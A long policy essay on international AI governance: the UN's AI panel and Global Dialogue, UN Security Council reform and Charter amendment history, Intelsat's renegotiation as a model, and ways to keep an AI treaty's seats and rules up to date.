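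Governments have a larger role in the UN's climate panel than in the AI panel. They help define its questions and approve the summaries of its reports, which makes the findings harder for them to disown but contributes to a cycle of six or seven years. The AI panel reports every year, and its independence suits a fast-moving subject, but a government that dislikes a finding can more easily say it never agreed to it. Both panels provide evidence that other bodies have to act on.

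The Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every state a voice. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In September they published a summary of where they thought governments agreed and where gaps remained, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). The next session is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs are expected to work towards common understandings on priorities.

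A government can use the Dialogue to raise an issue, find allies and question the leading AI states in public. But even if every other state objected there to an American or Chinese policy, the country responsible would not have to change it. The Center on International Cooperation notes that universal membership makes the forum legitimate but also makes substantive agreement harder.

China's World AI Cooperation Organization offers another route. China proposed it in July 2025 and launched it a year later in Shanghai. Its 29 signatories are mostly low- and middle-income countries and make up about one in seven UN members. Mills connects its appeal to a 2024 finding by the UN's advisory body on AI that 118 countries, overwhelmingly in the Global South, belonged to none of the main AI governance initiatives. The organisation emphasises technology transfer and development, which many of those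 countries want more urgently than rules for frontier training.

A state thinking of joining should first check whether every member has one vote, who elects the governing council and the head, and whether the host can block a change to the rules. In the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, for example, China has enough votes to block the major decisions that need 75% of the vote. Even with one vote per member, the others would have little influence if China paid for most of the programmes and could withdraw its money.

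In the Völkerrechtsblog article, Jianyun Huang, a researcher at Sun Yat-sen University in China, proposes an organisation in which states would be equal in the plenary bodies. They would start with a general treaty and add stricter protocols as they reached agreement. An advisory council would give affected communities, developers and governments an equal voice, and richer members would pay into a technology fund. Huang argues that equality would prevent technologically advanced countries from dominating. But the proposal leaves open how members would choose the governing council and how it would vote, which is where a leading state would have the most opportunity to dominate.

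### The Barbados summit

At a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, hosted by Barbados on 23 November 2026, Guterres said that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it and called for a global framework with independent oversight, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*. He wanted countries to use comparable evaluations and common terms and to learn from serious incidents, while keeping their national approaches. He also repeated his proposal for a global fund to build AI capacity.

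The practical part of this programme may matter as much as the call for a voice. A country with its own testing institute can check whether a model works safely in its languages and hospitals, and can challenge a developer's claims with evidence. The UN-backed capacity-building network now has 27 centres across five regions. But the programme would not change who makes decisions about frontier training, and a fund with voluntary contributions would depend on rich states' goodwill.

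Barbados has shown that a small state can change policy without much voting power. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, launched the Bridgetown Initiative in 2022 to reform lending by the IMF and the World Bank. In 2023 the World Bank offered to let small states pause debt repayments after a disaster, an idea Barbados had promoted. It helped that the request was specific, had many supporters and cost the lenders little. Letting inspectors into American and Chinese data centres would be a much bigger concession for the leading AI states, so moral pressure alone is unlikely to secure it.

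### The reply that a wide body would be too slow

The main objection to giving these states a say is that it would slow decisions. Opponents of a larger Security Council argue that more members would make its negotiations harder, which Winther describes as one of the two basic positions in the reform debate. The UN's record on AI partly supports the objection. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a scientific panel, but its members took office nearly seventeen months later. Frontier developers released several generations of models in that time. A body that needed every government's approval for each safety test would be too slow to be useful.

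A small membership does not guarantee speed either. Even two states can deadlock if each has a veto, and the five permanent members have held up even routine Security Council business for months. The rule for what happens when members don't agree often matters more than the number of members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, a surprise inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council votes to stop it within twelve hours.

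An AI charter could let technical staff and a small council order short halts and extend them. The wider membership would vote on the rules those bodies apply, on their leaders and on an annual review of their decisions. Most states would then have no say in the first few days of an emergency. In return, the charter should guarantee that they receive the evidence within a fixed period and can change the rule for the next emergency, so that a quick decision by a few governments does not become permanent.

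## Make the seats and rules changeable

States that accept a small council today will want to know whether they can change it later. At San Francisco in 1945, the UN Charter's sponsors answered smaller states' objections to the veto partly by promising that a later conference could review the whole document. No such conference has met, and governments have enlarged the Security Council only once.

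### How governments can amend the Charter

Under Article 108, an amendment to the UN Charter needs the votes of two-thirds of the General Assembly's members, which now means 129 of 193. Two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it through their own constitutional procedures. Any 65 states can stop an amendment by withholding their votes or ratifications. A single permanent member can stop one by never ratifying it, without casting a public vote or giving a reason.

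Article 109 allows a review conference in which every UN member has one vote. Two-thirds of the Assembly together with any nine members of the Council can call one, so no permanent member can veto the meeting. But the conference's proposals would need the same ratifications as any other amendment, including those of all five permanent members.

The founders made it easier to call a conference to review the Charter in the UN's tenth year, when it needed only a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members. In November 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one "at an appropriate time", and the Council agreed the next month despite a Soviet vote against, but they set no date (Ryan 2026, *Reviewing the UN Charter*). The leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a conference again in November 2024. Ryan accepts that the prospects for an amendment are bleak but thinks a conference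 would put the permanent members under public pressure to respond. The Assembly already debates Council reform every year, so the added pressure would be small unless the conference agreed on a single text.

### The enlargement of 1965

By December 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to 113, mostly because colonies in Africa and Asia had become independent. The Council still had six elected seats. Under an informal 1946 agreement, two went to Latin America and one each to Western Europe, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and the British Commonwealth.

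On 17 December 1963 the Assembly voted 97 to 11, with 4 abstentions, to add four elected seats. The Chinese government in Taiwan was the only permanent member to vote in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. All five nevertheless ratified the amendment within 21 months. The Soviet Union had long refused to consider changing the Charter while Taiwan held China's seat, but it ratified first, in February 1965. The United States ratified last, on 31 August 1965, and the amendment took effect that day. The Assembly had asked for ratifications by 1 September.

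The African and Asian states succeeded largely because they had agreed on one text. That text specified regional shares, so governments also knew what they were voting for. Moscow and Washington were competing for influence in the new states, and neither would have wanted to be the one that kept them out. The amendment also took little from the permanent members, since it left their seats and vetoes alone. India's ambassador to the UN, Harish Parvathaneni, argues that it even strengthened them, because the ratio of permanent to elected members went from 5:6 to 5:10 (Daily Pioneer's *India says new UNSC permanent members without veto would be “second-class”* (2026)). The two voting power indices give conflicting results on whether it did.

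A later amendment, which took effect in 1968, changed the number of Council votes needed to call a review conference, and another in 1973 enlarged the UN's Economic and Social Council. No amendment has taken a right away from a permanent member.

### What each group wants

Since 2009 governments have discussed reform in the Intergovernmental Negotiations, a series of informal Assembly meetings. The main positions are far apart.

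| Group | What it wants | What it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| G4 (Brazil, Germany, India, Japan) | 25 or 26 members, with six new permanent seats | Longer elected terms in place of permanent seats |
| Uniting for Consensus (twelve states, including Italy, Pakistan and South Korea) | More elected seats, some with longer terms | Any new permanent seat |
| African Union | At least two permanent seats with a veto, and five elected seats | Permanent seats without a veto |
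| China | More seats for developing countries, with priority for Africa | Deadlines, or a draft text before there is consensus |
| Russia | More seats for Africa and Asia | More seats for Western states |

The six permanent seats the G4 proposes would go to Africa, the Asia-Pacific region, Latin America and Western Europe, according to New Kerala's *G4 Nations Demand Urgent UN Security Council Reform to Prevent Human Suffering*. As a concession, the G4 has also offered that new permanent members would promise not to use the veto for fifteen years, pending a review, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Confronts Security Council Veto*.

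Uniting for Consensus wants to abolish the veto and, until then, to limit its use in cases such as mass atrocities (The Express Tribune's *Pakistan among 12 countries opposing new permanent UN Security Council seats* (2026)). It argues that more elected seats would be the fairest way to address Africa's underrepresentation.

African leaders have made the same demands since 2005. In 2025, 18 of the 24 Chapter VII resolutions the Council adopted concerned Africa, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UNGA81* (2026), and no African state could veto any of them. In April 2026 the African states presented a formal model for a Council of at least 26 members. Kenya's representative told that meeting that Africa's demand for equal rights did not mean it endorsed the veto, according to a United Nations transcript. Kenya was rejecting a reform that would give Africa second-class membership. The African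 Union would choose the candidates and the General Assembly would elect them, but the Union has not decided which states would get the permanent seats.

The three Western permanent members have been more open to new members. Britain and France support permanent seats for the G4 states and for Africa. In 2024 the United States backed two permanent African seats, though without a veto. ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026) notes that this offer came from the Biden administration. Governments risk little by supporting new seats while they can rely on others to block them.

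### The talks in autumn 2026

Kuwait and the Netherlands, which co-chaired the talks in the Assembly's last session, tried to bridge the gap with "fixed regional seats". *Recent developments and current state of the Inter-Governmental Negotiation (IGN)* (AlBanai, 2026), the Kuwaiti co-chair's account, describes six or seven new seats, each belonging to a region. The Assembly would elect states to these seats for longer terms and could re-elect them up to twice. The states holding them would have a veto. The Council would have no more than about 22 members, and a review clause would let governments adjust the arrangement.

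The G4 rejected the idea in February 2026, arguing that a state could not count on keeping one of these seats, so the seats were really elected ones (Yamazaki, *Joint G4 Statement by Brazil, Germany, India, and Japan*, 2026). China has spoken favourably of regional, rotating seats, though it does not say whether their holders should have a veto (Global Times, *UN Security Council reform should address over-representation of developed countries*, 2026).

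On 28 July the General Assembly postponed the talks on Security Council reform to its next session, an "annual ritual" according to IANS's *India decries UNSC reform held hostage by small group* (2026). China welcomed the decision and called for consensus among member states (Xinhua, *China welcomes rollover of intergovernmental negotiations on Security Council reform*, 2026). In September the G4's foreign ministers complained of eighteen years without substantive results (Open Magazine, *18 Years of Talks, No Reform*, 2026). They want the talks to start from a draft text that reflects the majority's views. *Can majority support alone bring about Security Council reform?* (Yokota, 2026) points out that general support for expansion is not the same as votes for a particular amendment. Governments that agree on new permanent seats can still disagree about who gets them and whether they carry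 a veto.

India rejected the main compromise on 26 October. Parvathaneni told the Assembly that permanent members without a veto would be "second-class" and that all permanent members must have the veto for as long as it exists. IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026) reported that he also called the insistence on consensus a "disguised, de facto veto". The Assembly's 2008 decision to begin the talks asked for the "widest possible political acceptance", which is a lower standard than consensus. But a vote would not be enough on its own, because an amendment would still need 129 votes and ratification by all five permanent members.

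A few days earlier, Pakistan had opposed new permanent seats with or without a veto (Radio Pakistan, *Pakistan opposes additional permanent seats on UNSC*, 2026). At the end of October, a Russian diplomat said that no plan had the support of an overwhelming majority (RIA Novosti, *Согласованной модели реформы Совбеза ООН пока нет*, 2026). Further meetings are due in December (Sevriuk and Kostina, *Масса вето*, 2026), and the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, says he intends to lead the reform process (IANS, *UNGA president 'intends to lead' UNSC reform process*, 2026).

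### Why each group prefers no change to its second choice

Governments have enlarged the Council only once in eighty years, so each group has to assume that the next amendment will last for decades. Accepting a poor compromise could therefore be worse than waiting.

Longer elected terms would probably end any chance of permanent seats for the G4. Its members would still have to campaign and could lose, as Germany did in June 2026. In the meantime, they can keep running for ordinary seats.

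Many members of Uniting for Consensus have a neighbour or rival that would gain a permanent seat under the G4 plan. Pakistan's is India, South Korea's is Japan, and Italy's is Germany. Under the present rules, each has the same formal status as its rival.

African governments have more bargaining power before the Charter is amended than they would have afterward. Their 54 votes and the 12 votes of the Uniting for Consensus group total 66, one more than is needed to block any amendment. If they accepted permanent seats without a veto, they would have little left to trade for the veto later. In 2005 the G4 and the African Union submitted rival drafts. African leaders refused to drop the veto from their draft, and neither draft came to a vote.

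The permanent members lose the least from deadlock. They keep their vetoes without having to defend them in a vote on an amendment, and they can blame the other groups for failing to agree.

A review clause like the one in the co-chairs' proposal should make compromise easier, because governments could correct a mistake later. But it would help little if every correction needed another amendment to the UN Charter under Article 108. A clause that let the Assembly reassign the new seats by a vote would help more, but the permanent members would have to ratify that clause too.

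### How Intelsat was renegotiated

Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites, replaced its first rules within nine years, and the United States gave up a guaranteed majority of the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes the original rules, which the founders called interim. Each member's votes depended on its expected use of the system, so the United States began with about 60%. New members together could take no more than 17%, which kept the American share above 50%.

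That majority was not enough for fourteen kinds of important decision, which also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European member had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if members had not agreed after sixty days. The Europeans could delay a launch but could not stop it if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

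The interim agreement also obliged the United States to convene talks on permanent rules:

1. In December 1968 Intelsat's governing committee reported on the options.
2. The first conference met in Washington in February 1969, and a preparatory committee then reduced the number of competing proposals.
3. Japan and Australia offered a compromise at the second conference in early 1970, and a working group turned it into a draft.
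4. A final conference in April and May 1971 settled the remaining points, with a two-thirds majority needed to change the draft.
5. The new agreement took effect in February 1973, after two-thirds of the members had signed it.

The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's share to its actual use of the system, but capped the American vote at 40% however much the United States used it. Members decided every year who qualified for the board, and each state had one vote in a separate assembly. COMSAT, the American company that had managed Intelsat, handed over that job by 1979.

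The United States also lost its veto on the board. A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two-thirds of the votes or all but three governors, whatever their share of the votes. The largest member could block the first route but not the second.

The renegotiation worked partly because the United States had accepted it in advance. Washington wanted a quick agreement in 1964, and Forethought describes it as promising later talks in exchange for speed, though it expected those talks to bring less favourable terms. Unlike the UN's 1955 decision, the promise came with a timetable. The United States also needed its partners, because an international call required a ground station at both ends, and a system that other countries resented would have defeated the American aim of winning influence in the Cold War.

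Intelsat's interim rules would have stayed in force until members agreed on new ones, so the United States could have kept its majority by dragging out the talks. It gave up that majority because cooperation was still worth more to it. Forethought thinks the comparison holds despite the differences between satellites and AGI, and points out that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. That dependence could shrink once a project has its chips and a working model. A promise to renegotiate "Intelsat for AGI" should therefore include a default that weakens the United States' position if talks stall. For example, its share of the votes could fall from 52% to 40% if members had not agreed on permanent rules by a fixed date. It could still block major decisions, which need two-thirds, but it could no longer win ordinary votes alone.

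### Ways to keep an AI charter up to date

An AI charter will go out of date faster than the UN Charter did. DeepSeek was founded only in 2023, yet MIRI's draft treaty used its R1 model as a reference point for setting limits. The United States and China may still lead in five years, but another state could join them, or the important work could move to a part of the industry that the drafters did not think to measure.

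| Method | Working example | What happens if governments disagree | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1995 | The arrangement lapses | Inspections stop |
| Scheduled review | Non-Proliferation Treaty conferences every five years | The old rules continue | Reviews become a ritual |
| Seats or votes reassigned by formula | Voting in the EU's Council | The new allocation applies | States manipulate the measure |
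| Amendment by a large majority | Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | The old rules continue unless enough states agree | Outvoted states leave |

An expiry date gives the states outside the leading group something to bargain with. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 for an initial 25 years. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and in return the nuclear powers promised to complete a ban on nuclear tests by 1996. Governments finished the test ban treaty on time, but it has never taken effect, and the states without nuclear weapons can no longer threaten to let the Non-Proliferation Treaty lapse. They might have done better with ten-year renewals.

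Letting an agreement expire is dangerous when both sides need it but cannot settle on a replacement. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, before the two governments had agreed on a successor. An AI charter should therefore let the allocation of seats expire while the inspectors' mandate continues.

Reviews are the easiest method to accept because they commit nobody to a result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty review conferences in 2015 and 2022 both ended without an agreed document. A review is more useful when a failure to agree triggers an automatic change.

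A formula can make that change automatic. Most laws in the EU's Council need the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, and the EU updates the population figures every year. No government has to consent to losing voting weight when its population falls. IMF quotas, by contrast, change only when members vote to change them.

For an AI body, an impartial committee could apply the seat test every five years, using a three-year average. The new allocation would take effect unless two-thirds of the members objected. A state that lost its guaranteed seat could keep an ordinary vote for one more term, which would give it less reason to leave.

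Rules about technical limits need to change more often than seats do. Under the Montreal Protocol, members can speed up the phase-out of chemicals the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment." If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds vote is enough, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. An adjustment binds all members, including those who voted against it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. An AI treaty could treat lowering a computing threshold as an adjustment and adding a new kind of inspection as an amendment.

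The charter itself could have two routes to amendment, as Intelsat's did. An Intelsat amendment took effect once it was approved either by two-thirds of the member states, if they held at least two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85% of the states, regardless of shares. A member with a large share could therefore help block an amendment that divided the membership, but not one that nearly every other state supported.

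### The case for fixed rules

Leading AI states may refuse to join if the others can later rewrite the terms. A veto over new inspection powers would mean little to Washington or Beijing if two-thirds of the members could remove it. Nor could either government take back what inspectors had already learned about its data centres. US senators asked to approve the treaty would want to know whether later changes could bind the country without their consent.

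Fixed rules can protect the other states too. If AI makes the leading states much more powerful, they will have more leverage at the next negotiation than they have now. A guaranteed share of the benefits, or the right of a group of smaller states to block a new rule, is safer in a part of the charter that the leading states cannot easily reopen.

The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but the UN's founders declared at San Francisco that it would not force a member to stay if an amendment changed that member's rights and obligations in a way it could not accept. This gives states some protection against being outvoted, but an AI agreement could end if a leading AI state could leave easily. The agreement's conditions on withdrawal, including the loss of training licences, would therefore also need to apply to states that leave over an amendment.

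Drafters could protect a short list of rules and make the rest easier to change. The list would cover which decisions a leading AI state can veto, how inspectors handle secrets, the other states' power to block new rules, and every council member's right to the same reports. Changing any of these would need the consent of every leading AI state and a large majority of the others. The charter would protect the powers that come with a guaranteed seat, but not any particular state's right to keep one.

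The United States and China would find a formula for seats easiest to accept at the start, because both expect to pass any reasonable test for years. A state that had begun to fall behind would have strong reason to resist one, so drafters should not leave it for the first review.
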